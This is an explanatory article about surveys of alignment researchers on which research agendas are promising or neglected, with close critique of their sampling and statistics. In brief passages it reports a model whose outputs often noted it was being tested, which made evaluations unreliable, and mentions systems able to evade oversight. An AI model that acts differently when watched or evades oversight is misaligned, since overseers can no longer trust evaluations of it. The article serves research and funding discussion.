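# Surveys of alignment researchers on promising and neglected research agendas

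## What do these surveys ask, and of whom?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what their designers or users intend. Between 2024 and 2026, at least four groups surveyed people who do this research or closely related work about which lines of research look promising, which need more money, and whether the field covers enough of the possible approaches. Funders and newcomers have few other numbers on these questions.

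The word "alignment" is rather loose. Casper and Mindermann (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that a common definition includes an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Scientists do not yet know what goals, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most current work is about behaviour.

### The main kinds of research

A research agenda is a line of technical work with a shared method and account of how it would reduce risk. The best-known classification comes from the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), an index of active projects with four groups: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the alignment problem, and theory. Evaluations and interpretability both fall under understanding existing models, but they differ enough to describe separately.

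Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a later edition of the same index, lists separate kinds for autonomous action, knowledge useful in building biological or chemical weapons, and a model's awareness of its own situation. They are meant to reveal dangerous abilities early enough for developers to add safeguards.

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Its most ambitious practitioners try to reconstruct the whole learned algorithm so that they could spot a model that plans harm and then edit or delete it. Others skip the full reconstruction and use lighter tools, such as a probe for signs of a hidden goal. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists this approach as pragmatic interpretability.

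Training and monitoring methods for present models are the largest and most varied family of research agendas. Researchers train models on human feedback, steer their outputs by adjusting their internal activity, read their written reasoning for signs of deception, and add filters around them. Much of this work is called "prosaic alignment". Researchers who pursue it are betting that methods that work on today's systems will also work, more or less, on later ones.

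Some researchers want AI to do much of the alignment work. The central idea is scalable oversight, in which less capable overseers supervise more capable systems, for example by judging a debate between two systems. Nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned, a difficulty that Casper and Mindermann call a core research gap.

Theory work is mathematical or conceptual research that does not depend on experiments with current models. A theorist might ask what it would take for an agent to accept correction from people, or whether anyone could design a provably safe system.

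Gavin warned that these categories overlap substantially and that readers would probably dislike them, and doubted that evaluations count as alignment rather than safety in a wider sense. The overlap matters here because the surveys divide the field differently. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, took its groups from the 2023 index. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides much of the same ground into 105 sub-areas under 20 headings. A high rating for "interpretability" in one survey therefore has no single counterpart in the other.

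### Why ask researchers at all

Alignment researchers mostly have no equivalent of the medical trial, which can show that one treatment saves more lives than another. This is partly because many of them worry about a capable system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, and good test results are poor evidence against that. For example, Casper and Mindermann report that the evaluator Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model's outputs often mentioned being tested, and concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

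Researchers can measure progress on narrow problems, for example by counting how often a filter stops an attack. But no experiment compares an interpretability programme with a theory programme to show which one lowered the chance of catastrophe. Prices don't help much either. Customers pay for a model that follows instructions today, but preventing a disaster benefits everyone, and no buyer could check that the work prevented it.

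O'Brien and colleagues list uncertainty about how best to spend additional money as one of the field's bottlenecks, along with shortages of funding and skilled researchers. They argue that without guidance, funders and newcomers may simply follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out less publicised work that would do more good. Gavin had a more basic complaint in 2023: the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, or of what they had abandoned, and the active agendas had changed completely over five years.

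Polling researchers is a low-effort response to this. It relies on the assumptions that people who work on these problems know something about which ones will prove solvable, and that averaging their answers cancels some of their individual mistakes. Either assumption could be false. Averaging helps most when people's mistakes are independent, and researchers who have all read the same few essays may make the same mistakes.

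Interviews are the main alternative to polls. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer working with the research organisation FAR.AI spoke to people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, the interviewer asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Participants were told to answer from their own view of the world and not defer to others. Interviews provide reasons, which ratings do not, but the questions changed gradually over the course of the project, so the answers can't be counted like votes.

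### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and the margin

People who compare causes or research areas usually ask about three qualities. Importance is how far risk would fall if researchers solved an area's central problems. Tractability is how much progress a stated amount of extra money or effort would produce. Neglectedness is how little effort an area receives relative to what it merits.

Respondents can't look up any of these quantities, so their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. To measure importance, O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. To measure tractability, they asked how far respondents agreed that about $10 million more in funding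 over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Respondents answered both questions on a five-point Likert scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

Agreement of this kind measures respondents' confidence that an area meets a threshold, not how much harm the research would prevent. A respondent could give the top mark both to an area that would prevent accidents with a few hundred deaths and to one that would prevent extinction. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that their framing, with its $10 million and two years, puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. They then multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get a "promise" score, which has a maximum of 25 and does not include neglectedness.

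To see how much that omission can matter, suppose a field has 100 researchers and three areas, and somebody knows how many people each area merits.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Researchers now | Researchers merited | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| C | 3.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 8 | 20 | 12 |

Area A ranks first on promise and last on neglect, because it already has 20 more people than it merits. Area C is the reverse. More money might still produce visible progress in A, which is all the tractability question is about. It doesn't cover whether the same money would do more in C.

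The problem is that survey respondents must each decide privately how many researchers an agenda merits, whereas the example supplies that number. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to instil compassion for all sentient beings in AI systems, ran into this problem when it surveyed people on the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. In *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* (2026), the group explains that some people seem to have measured neglect against the moral stakes and others against what most of the public cares about.

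A marginal question is meant to avoid the problem by asking only where the next unit of money or effort should go. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) added a footnote to one of CaML's statements clarifying that it was about the best use of the next dollar, not which area mattered more overall. In the example, the answer to the marginal question is C, though the overall answer may well be A.

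Even a question about marginal resources can be read in two ways. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) asked whether, "on the current margin", the community should put more or fewer resources into each of several risks and fields. A reader commented that some respondents might have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others imagined a fixed one, where more for one area means less for another. Someone who thinks every area deserves more would therefore answer differently depending on which budget they imagined.

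### The four surveys

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports on the earliest of the four. The company polled alignment researchers separately from members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. IAPS's survey followed in the winter of 2024–25. The other two, from 2026, are CaML's polls and a questionnaire for people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field of existential risk.

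| Survey | When | Respondents | Recruitment | Question about priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE Studio | Opened February 2024, results May 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Open posts on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum; $40 to charity for each eligible respondent | How promising is each research direction? (five points, "very unpromising" to "very promising") |
| IAPS (O'Brien and colleagues) | 21 December 2024 to 4 March 2025 | 53 of 515 people invited | Direct invitations, mainly to authors of key papers in each area | Would solving this area significantly cut the risk of severe harm? Would $10 million over two years bring measurable progress? (five points each, disagree to agree) |
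| Summit on Existential Security (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*) | February 2026 | 59 attendees who consented to publication | The summit's own guest list | Should each risk or field get more or fewer resources on the current margin? (five points, "much less" to "much more") Which sub-fields, up to three, most need significantly more? |
| CaML (CaML) | Public polls opened 30 July 2026 | A named panel of 14; 1,444 public votes across 15 statements | CaML's own panel; open polls on the EA Forum, advertised on LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten | Do you agree with this statement? (11 points; some statements concern the next dollar, others neglect or progress) |

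None of the organisers asked people to rate a single list of areas on all three of importance, tractability and neglectedness. AE Studio let respondents interpret "promising" for themselves, and its researchers' write-up treats the ratings as a measure of what people are excited about, which could mix judgements of importance and tractability, and perhaps taste. The researchers also asked respondents to predict how the rest of the community would answer.

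The samples differ at least as much as the questions. AE Studio's survey was open to anyone who saw the forum posts and considered themselves an alignment researcher, and most respondents were under 30. About 40% had two or more years in the field, though 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. O'Brien and colleagues instead invited people with a publication record. Roughly one in ten took part, and they were encouraged to rate only areas they knew well. The ratings therefore draw on expertise, but they will often come from people who chose to work in the area and would gain from more funding for it.

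The summit questionnaire lists technical AI safety research as one of 14 sub-fields, alongside others such as policy and relations between China and the United States, so the answers bear on how much alignment research should get overall but hardly at all on how to divide it. Readers objected to the guest list. One estimated that the guests came from a circle that accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that the organisers had circulated memos arguing for some of the priorities in the poll. A reply on the organisers' behalf conceded that the event was selective, but said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

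CaML counted votes rather than voters, with an average of about 96 votes per statement, and the same person could vote on all fifteen statements. Most of the panel work on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and one reader judged about five of the 14 panelists to be primarily researchers on animal welfare or digital sentience. The statements follow CaML's interests, as the group acknowledges, and only a few touch on technical agendas.

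Sponsors of other surveys have interests too. AE Studio pursues neglected approaches to alignment and says openly that it would like to see more of them. That is a reason to read its survey's ratings separately from the recommendations built on them, but not to discard the data, which the company released in anonymised form.

The four surveys had different respondents and different questions, so they do not form a time series. An area that looks popular in 2024 and unpopular in 2026 may have lost support, or the difference may only reflect the change in respondents and questions.

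### Polls and consensus documents

Governments and research institutes also publish lists of priorities based on agreement rather than a count of opinions. The most prominent recent one is the Singapore Consensus, whose second edition appeared in July 2026. According to Casper and Mindermann, two of its three lead writers, the writers started from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science backed by 29 governments, and other recent attempts to set research priorities. The writers sent a draft to a steering committee and to all participants in a conference in Singapore on 18 and 19 May, then revised it over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

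The result sorts research into risk assessment, development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and the resilience of society, each with its own list of open problems, but does not rank any of them. The writers single out some work as critical in light of the past year: measures against misuse, safety for models whose weights anyone can download, and evaluations and controls that hold up against systems able to evade oversight. They do not order or score these, or say how many contributors backed each one. They report a high level of agreement on priorities, but add in the conclusion that contributors do not all agree on how best to prioritise the objectives listed. O'Brien and colleagues had already observed that neither the 2025 edition nor similar overviews tried to rank research directions, and gave this as a reason for running a survey.

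The drafting process explains much of this. A topic stays in a consensus text if most contributors find it acceptable, so the list tends to be long and mildly worded, and readers can't tell a topic that everyone strongly supports from one that no one objected to. In a poll, the spread of the ratings shows disagreement. The Consensus does have a wide range of contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of government AI institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. The employers that AE Studio lists for its respondents include no Chinese companies.

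## Which agendas did alignment researchers rate most promising in 2024?

Respondents to AE Studio's survey were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. They ranked methods for making current models behave second, plans to have AI do the alignment work third, and theory last. As a group, they also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment in time or that it was trying enough of the plausible approaches. AE Studio took these answers together as support for pursuing neglected approaches, which is a stronger claim than respondents made.

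### Who answered

AE Studio recruited almost all of its roughly 125 respondents through open forum posts. A commenter on the announcement, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher. The company replied that the form had questions to determine this, and it encouraged anyone "associated with alignment" to take part.

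The rules for the $40 charity donations were stricter, since only researchers with current grant funding qualified and the company stopped paying for new responses on 9 March 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, put the total at $3,720, or 93 donations, so about three quarters of the respondents triggered one. The others may have lacked a grant or answered too late.

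About three quarters of respondents had more than one year in the field and only 40% had two or more, so roughly a third had between one and two. The list of employers includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, but not Google DeepMind. A listing means only that at least one person from that organization took part and chose to name their employer.

One reader, who had given up on the form partway through, expected a poor sample because a long questionnaire from a little-known company would put off busy people. They also expected that the respondents who said they led organisations would mostly run small, informal groups. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and that $40 for 15 minutes amounted to $160 an hour. Both sides can be right, because a funded researcher with 18 months' experience is an alignment researcher, but not who most readers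 picture when they hear that "alignment researchers" favour an agenda.

The donation may have attracted some people more than others. Respondents directed 37 of the 93 payments to AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. One of these respondents later said they had heard about the survey in the camp's Slack, had filled it in largely for the $40, and were not sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Only seven respondents said they were involved with the camp, though, so people from the camp can't have dominated the sample.

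AE Studio reports that excluding various groups of respondents did not change its main results. This is reassuring about the broad order of the agendas, but at least one opinion in the data did differ between groups. A reader who split the sample found that about 55% of respondents with a published paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those without one. A random sample of 125 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on a figure near 50%. This sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger by an amount nobody can calculate.

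### How the ratings worked

AE Studio asked about the broad groups in the 2023 *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* rather than about individual agendas. The review's compilers had put each piece of work in exactly one group and acknowledged that even a list of links involves many subjective choices. One group, on controlling AI systems, combined work on deception, model editing, value alignment and the robustness of a system's goals. A respondent who thought the work on deception was vital and the work on goal robustness was hopeless had to give the whole group a single rating.

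To compare the groups, AE Studio counted "very unpromising" as −2 points, "somewhat unpromising" as −1, the midpoint as 0, "somewhat promising" as +1 and "very promising" as +2, then added up each group's points. With 125 respondents, a group's total could range from −250 to +250.

A total of this kind hides disagreement. If all 125 respondents called an area somewhat promising, it would get 125 points. If 83 called another area very promising, 41 (about a third) called it somewhat unpromising and one was neutral, that area would also get 125 points (166 minus 41). A funder looking for long shots might prefer the second area, while one who wanted a safe choice would prefer the first.

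The order AE Studio found was:

1. Evaluations and interpretability.
2. "Prosaic" methods for present models, such as removing deception, fine-tuning or editing models, and making their goals robust.
3. Having AI solve the problem. AE Studio's main example was superalignment, OpenAI's plan to build automated alignment researchers.
4. Theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility, which means an AI system's willingness to accept correction.

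AE Studio listed evaluations and interpretability in joint first place, so its ranking doesn't show which one respondents preferred. The company wrote that respondents were "even less excited" about theory than about having AI solve the problem, but didn't give the totals in its text. The gap could therefore be narrow or wide, and respondents may still have thought theory promising. Readers can calculate the gaps from the anonymised answers in the *alignment survey dashboard*, the project's public code repository.

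Some other evidence from 2024 fits this order. Commenting on the results, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, said its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors had similar priorities: understanding existing models first, then controlling AI or having it solve the alignment problem, then theory. In the 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, people were also most excited about interpretability and evaluations, along with governance, which AE Studio's list of technical groups did not include.

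However, these sources aren't really independent. MATS was among the employers in AE Studio's sample, and 26 respondents chose it to receive their donation. Applicants to a training programme also have reason to favour areas with plenty of mentors and jobs. The agreement between the sources makes it less likely that the order is a fluke of who saw two forum posts, but it doesn't show that these preferences are right.

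AE Studio suspected that researchers rated evaluations and interpretability highly because progress there is direct, measurable and prestigious in the short term. It called these areas a local optimum, meaning that they are better than similar agendas but perhaps not the best available. The ratings fit this explanation, but they would look the same if respondents favoured these areas because they expected them to reduce risk the most.

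The third group has changed the most since then. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, the same month AE Studio published its results, but work on the idea continued. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures, including deception. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced human researchers, and their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Respondents who rated this group low in 2024 because AI could not yet do useful research would have to reconsider, but those who worried about failures that nobody knows how to measure would have less reason to, because the agents were working towards scores that people had already defined.

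### Does impatience predict a liking for theory?

AE Studio included psychological scales in the survey. People who discounted the future more steeply tended to see more promise in theory work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). The company measured discounting with some questions from the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, in which people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. It suggested that steep discounters feel less urgency about alignment and are therefore happier with research that has no immediate use.

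The correlation of 0.19 is small, though the company called it moderate. Differences in discounting account for less than 4% of the variation in ratings of theory (0.19 squared is 0.036). The explanation is also too easy, because the opposite correlation could have been explained by saying that people who dislike waiting avoid research that takes decades to produce results.

The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. A p-value of 0.03 means that two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least this strong in about 3% of samples. That would be decent evidence if AE Studio had set out to test only this relationship, but the company describes the project as exploratory and doesn't report how many relationships it looked at.

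A rough count is possible. AE Studio names at least 12 scales: five for personality, three for moral values, and one each for risk-taking, discounting, self-control and communal orientation. Pairing them with the four groups of research gives 48 possible correlations. If none of the traits had anything to do with any of the ratings, luck alone would still be expected to produce 48 × 0.03, or about 1.4, results this strong. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97⁴⁸, which is 77%. (This treats the 48 as independent. They are not quite, so the figure is approximate.)

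The Bonferroni correction, a simple and rather strict remedy, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 48 comparisons the threshold is about 0.001, and 0.03 is nearly 30 times higher. Even if AE Studio had compared discounting only with the four groups, 0.03 would exceed the threshold of 0.0125. The company also had answers to at least 11 other statements about alignment. Including those raises the count to 180 comparisons and the expected number of chance results to more than five.

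The correlation is most likely noise, though a new survey could test it properly. AE Studio called for more tightly controlled follow-up studies.

### On track, and covering the ground

AE Studio also asked two questions about the field as a whole. The first was how much respondents agreed that current alignment research is on track to solve alignment before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree". The second was whether current research covers the plausible approaches well, and respondents generally thought that it does not.

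The first answer is more pessimistic than it looks, because most respondents did not expect AGI within five years. Presumably many of them doubted that the field would solve alignment even with more time than that. But they were not pessimistic about making significant progress before AGI, so many seem to have expected a lot of progress without a solution. That view also fits with the more than 60% of respondents who supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

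AE Studio states on its current website that fewer than 10% of alignment researchers expect present methods to succeed in time, but gives no source or date for the figure. If it comes from the 2024 survey, it describes the opinions of about 125 volunteers almost three years ago. Opinion has shifted since, though it is not known how those respondents would answer today. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Successive models have improved less abruptly than some people feared, which gives researchers a chance to correct mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, still fears that there is too little time for this.

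Respondents doubted that the field covers the plausible approaches, but they did not report how unevenly it divides its effort. A field can cover every approach and still concentrate its effort on one. Suppose there are 50 plausible approaches and 100 researchers. If ten researchers work on each of ten approaches, effort is even across those ten, but 40 approaches have nobody. If 51 researchers work on one approach and one works on each of the other 49, every approach has somebody, but about half the field is doing the same thing. Someone answering AE Studio's question might call coverage weak in the first case and strong in the second, though effort is far more concentrated in the second.

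AE Studio's website now says that the field's talent and funding "concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas". That may be true, but the 2024 survey can't confirm it because it didn't count the people working on each agenda or the money going to it.

The question also left respondents to decide which approaches were plausible. A researcher who thinks only six approaches could work might be satisfied with a field that seems far too narrow to a colleague who can think of 60. Coverage may be weak because researchers are working on the wrong approaches or because there are too few researchers.

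### What respondents wrote in

AE Studio let respondents write freely about what the field neglects and why. There was a lot of text, and the company acknowledged having strong views on the question, so it had a language model synthesise the answers. It then published the synthesis, the anonymised answers, and what it considered the four biggest takeaways.

Several of the complaints in that list are about how the field works more than about any missing agenda. Respondents saw poor coordination, little agreement on strategy and a small community that listens too much to a few leading thinkers. They also worried that the field has no objective way to measure whether research has any impact, and no good way to correct itself. Some thought that unclear standards for what makes someone an alignment researcher could reward good communicators over people who make progress.

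The other main theme was the need for help from outside computer science, and more than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. They asked for cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists in particular, and also mentioned neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy, but offered few practical suggestions for bringing these people in. AE Studio also identified brain-like AGI, research on AI systems that would work somewhat like the human brain, as a neglected area that newcomers could enter.

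Using a language model was a sensible precaution against picking only the answers the company liked, but the company still chose the four takeaways, which it labelled opinionated. Its staff have a background in neuroscience and brain–computer interfaces, and it wrote that it was excited to see brain-like AGI come up. It gave no counts, so readers can't tell whether three people mentioned the idea or 30. The takeaways are useful for seeing what some alignment researchers thought in early 2024, but much less useful for comparing how neglected different areas are.

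### From weak coverage to neglected approaches

AE Studio's main conclusion from all this was that additional neglected approaches are "very much worth identifying and pursuing". Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Current research is not on track to solve alignment before AGI.
2. Current research does not cover the plausible approaches well.
3. Therefore researchers and funders should put more into approaches that the field has neglected.

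The conclusion follows only if extra money or effort would do more good in a neglected approach than in an existing one. Suppose a search party has covered only a third of a valley and will probably not find a missing hiker before dark. Whether new volunteers should search the rest of the valley depends on where the hiker is likely to be. If all the footprints lead into the area already being searched, the volunteers should go there too.

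None of AE Studio's questions addressed this premise. Respondents rated how promising each group was and judged the field as a whole, but they did not compare the value of another dollar for interpretability with that of another dollar for an untried approach. O'Brien and colleagues worry that prevailing paradigms crowd out higher-leverage work, but they also present this as a risk rather than a measured result.

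AE Studio had made a more careful case before the survey, in a statement of its plans that compared neglected approaches to shots on goal. Suppose researchers have seriously explored k of n plausible approaches, and each of the remaining n − k has a small probability p of being crucial to alignment. If the probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one neglected approach is crucial is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With 100 neglected approaches at 1% each, that chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99%.

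AE Studio called this a highly simplified model. The arithmetic is correct, but the 63% depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Neglected approaches could all fail for the same reason. For example, AGI might arrive before anybody has time to develop a new method, or the companies that build the most capable systems might refuse to adopt outside methods. The table shows how the 63% changes under other assumptions. In the last two rows, each approach still has a 1% chance of success on average.

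| Assumption about 100 neglected approaches | Chance that at least one is crucial |
|---|---|
| Each has a 1% chance, independently | 63% |
| Each has a 0.1% chance, independently | 10% |
| 50% chance that all fail together; otherwise each has a 2% chance | 43% |
| 90% chance that all fail together; otherwise each has a 10% chance | 10% |

The model also leaves out costs. The 63% figure assumes that somebody tries all 100 approaches. If each trial costs $1 million, the 63% chance should be compared with what $100 million would achieve in interpretability or evaluations. The formula isn't enough for this comparison because it doesn't include the chance that an existing agenda succeeds.

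Diminishing returns could be a reason to work on neglected agendas. Researchers tend to try the easiest ideas in an area first, so the hundredth person to join an agenda will usually add less than the first, while an untouched area still has all its easy ideas. Early tests are often quick, too. A few months' work may show whether an idea deserves more, and a clear failure tells others not to repeat it. When asked whether the field was on track, the researchers who know the existing agendas best also did not expect those agendas to be enough.

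This is a good argument for many small bets, even if most neglected ideas are bad, but a much weaker one for moving a large part of the field. It also depends on approaches being neglected because nobody has got round to them. Some are neglected because capable people looked at them and decided they wouldn't work, and the coverage question doesn't distinguish between these cases.

AE Studio had a stake in the survey's results. Its earlier plans listed ten neglected ideas, including reverse-engineering the brain mechanisms behind empathy and altruism, and using brain–computer interfaces to map human values. The company is now recruiting researchers and looking for funders for this kind of work.

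AE Studio warned, though, that the ratings show only what an idiosyncratic set of current researchers think about the categories in one review, and that nobody should conclude from them that theorists ought to switch to interpretability. This is good advice, but it applies equally to the answers about coverage, which came from the same people. AE Studio discounted answers that went against its own approach more than answers that favoured it.

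In 2024 AE Studio expected its neglected approaches to fall mostly under theory, the lowest-rated group. The 2025 Shallow Review has an entry for its programme, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, and estimates that it has about 15 full-time workers. The review classes the programme as engineering, describes it as a search for overlooked ideas that researchers can test by experiment, and groups it with work on the behaviour of current models. The low rating for theory is therefore poor evidence for or against AE Studio's programme.

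## Do researchers know what their colleagues think?

People who choose an agenda partly because their colleagues value it need to know what those colleagues think. AE Studio tested whether its respondents knew this by having them rate two statements on each topic, first one of the form "I think X" and later one of the form "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X". Respondents predicted their colleagues' ranking of research agendas well, but misjudged their views on several other questions, including how soon AGI would arrive.

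### Own views and predicted views

The closest precedent in AI is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.) *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to the PhilPapers Surveys, in which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers compared philosophers' views with their beliefs about the profession. The NLP survey's organisers worried, for example, that junior researchers might avoid a topic they think important because they expect reviewers not to value it.

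The survey had 480 respondents, and the published results cover the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They then predicted what share of qualifying researchers would agree by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

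Respondents' largest error was about scaling. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but the average prediction was 47%. Respondents also underestimated support for using more insights from neighbouring sciences, such as cognitive science. The average prediction was 53%, but 82% were in favour, a result that only 11% of respondents expected.

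Gaps like these can come from uncertainty as well as from false beliefs. Michael and colleagues warn that respondents who are unsure may guess near 50%. Suppose half the respondents know that few colleagues believe in scaling and choose the lowest band, which counts as 10%, while the other half have no idea and choose the middle band, which counts as 50%. The average prediction is then 30%, well above 17%, though nobody firmly holds a false belief. Both of the survey's big errors are toward 50%. A prediction on the wrong side of 50% would be better evidence of a shared mistake.

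### What alignment researchers got right and wrong

AE Studio added up respondents' predicted ratings of the four groups of agendas in the same way as the real ones, and found that respondents were "impressively accurate". They correctly predicted that evaluations and interpretability would come first and theory last. This was a fairly easy test, because four groups can be ranked in only 24 ways and averaging removes many individual errors.

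The company gave a similar test to about 250 members of the effective altruism community, who misjudged their fellow members' views. They expected members to find AI risk and existential risk the most promising causes, but members preferred causes such as global health and animal welfare. On a five-point scale, the predicted mean for AI risk and existential risk was 4.43 and the actual mean was 3.84. The predictions were closer to how funding was allocated than to what members thought.

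The alignment researchers misjudged their colleagues' views in four ways that could affect what they choose to work on. One was about capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more powerful.

| Topic | Respondents' own views in early 2024 | What they expected of the community |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Alignment and capabilities work | Compatible | In conflict |
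| Making the field more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |

The errors about AGI and capabilities are the most convincing evidence that researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. In both cases, respondents predicted that the community leaned one way when they themselves leaned the other. Uncertainty can pull guesses towards the middle, which could partly explain the other two errors, but it can't move them to the opposite side.

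Respondents mostly disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals, or that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work would hardly speed it up. Respondents may instead believe that alignment work would speed it up but is worth doing anyway. Two respondents said these questions were unclear.

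A more general problem is that the predictions are worded ambiguously. A researcher who strongly agrees that "the community believes X" could mean that nearly everybody believes X, that they are sure a small majority does, or that its supporters believe it strongly. Unlike the NLP predictions, the five-point answers therefore can't be converted into percentages. AE Studio acknowledged this and proposed that a future survey let people predict the full spread of answers.

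Respondents were also predicting the views of the whole community, but the company checked their predictions against a sample of volunteers. If researchers who didn't answer the survey expected AGI sooner than those who did, some predictions that didn't match the sample may have been accurate for the community.

The result on multidisciplinary work looks much like the NLP survey's. Michael and colleagues asked why researchers don't already do more interdisciplinary work if 82% of them want it. They suggested that the answers may be partly wishful thinking, and that few researchers know how to get useful results from other fields. The same may be true in alignment, since respondents had few practical suggestions.

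### False consensus and pluralistic ignorance

AE Studio described its surprising results as a "false consensus effect". The term usually means that people who hold a view think it is more common than other people do. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) traces it to a 1977 experiment in which Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who were willing to wear the sign gave higher estimates of how many others would than those who weren't.

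Despite the name, this can be rational, as the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued, because a person's own opinion is a sample of one. Suppose a researcher considers every share of colleagues favouring theory work, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. If the researcher favours it, Bayes' rule raises the expected share from one half to two thirds, and if not, lowers it to one third. The two kinds of researcher would give estimates about 33 percentage points apart without either reasoning badly.

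Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. Typically, most people privately hold one view and think most others hold the opposite. The error about AGI fits this description well, as does the error about capabilities if respondents understood the questions. The results on multidisciplinary work and on progress before AGI fit it less well, because respondents seem to have expected weak support rather than opposition.

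In all four cases, respondents underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them. This is not false consensus in the usual sense, where people project their own views onto others and tend to overestimate agreement. Testing for that effect would require splitting respondents by their own answers and comparing the two groups' predictions. The company's write-up reports only results for the whole sample, but anyone could run this test because the anonymised data are public.

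### What it means that researchers know the ranking

Researchers predicted the ranking accurately, so neither term applies, at least to the group as a whole. The simplest explanation is that most people in the field know what the others prefer.

A group's average prediction can also be right when its members know nothing about each other's views, if each member assumes that everyone agrees with them. If 70 of 100 researchers think interpretability is promising, those 70 will predict 100% support and the other 30 will predict none, so the average prediction will be 70%, which is correct. But AE Studio's respondents were not simply projecting their own views. That would have made their predictions about AGI just as accurate, and those predictions were less accurate.

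Even if the ranking is common knowledge, that doesn't explain how it came about. Perhaps 100 researchers each studied the agendas, reached similar conclusions and discussed them, or perhaps only five did so and the other 95 adopted their conclusions. In both cases the ratings would agree and everybody could predict them. The accuracy of the predictions is a sign only that researchers know each other's opinions, although Berg and colleagues took it as a sign that researchers' models of the field are well calibrated. Accurate predictions are not evidence that evaluations will reduce risk more than theory will.

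The result makes it less likely that researchers are following a consensus that doesn't exist. If many of them privately doubted interpretability but worked on it because they thought everyone else believed in it, the predicted ratings should be clearly higher than the real ones. The effective altruists' answers about AI risk show this pattern, but the alignment researchers' ranking does not. The pattern would also be absent if researchers had sincerely adopted their colleagues' opinion.

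Mistakes about colleagues' views on other questions could still affect which agendas researchers choose. A researcher who wrongly thinks that colleagues all expect AGI by early 2029 might drop a slow project for fear of looking naive, and one who expects disapproval might avoid useful work that could also advance capabilities. AE Studio recommends that communities check their beliefs about themselves fairly regularly, as forecasters practise calibration, which seems sensible and easy to do.

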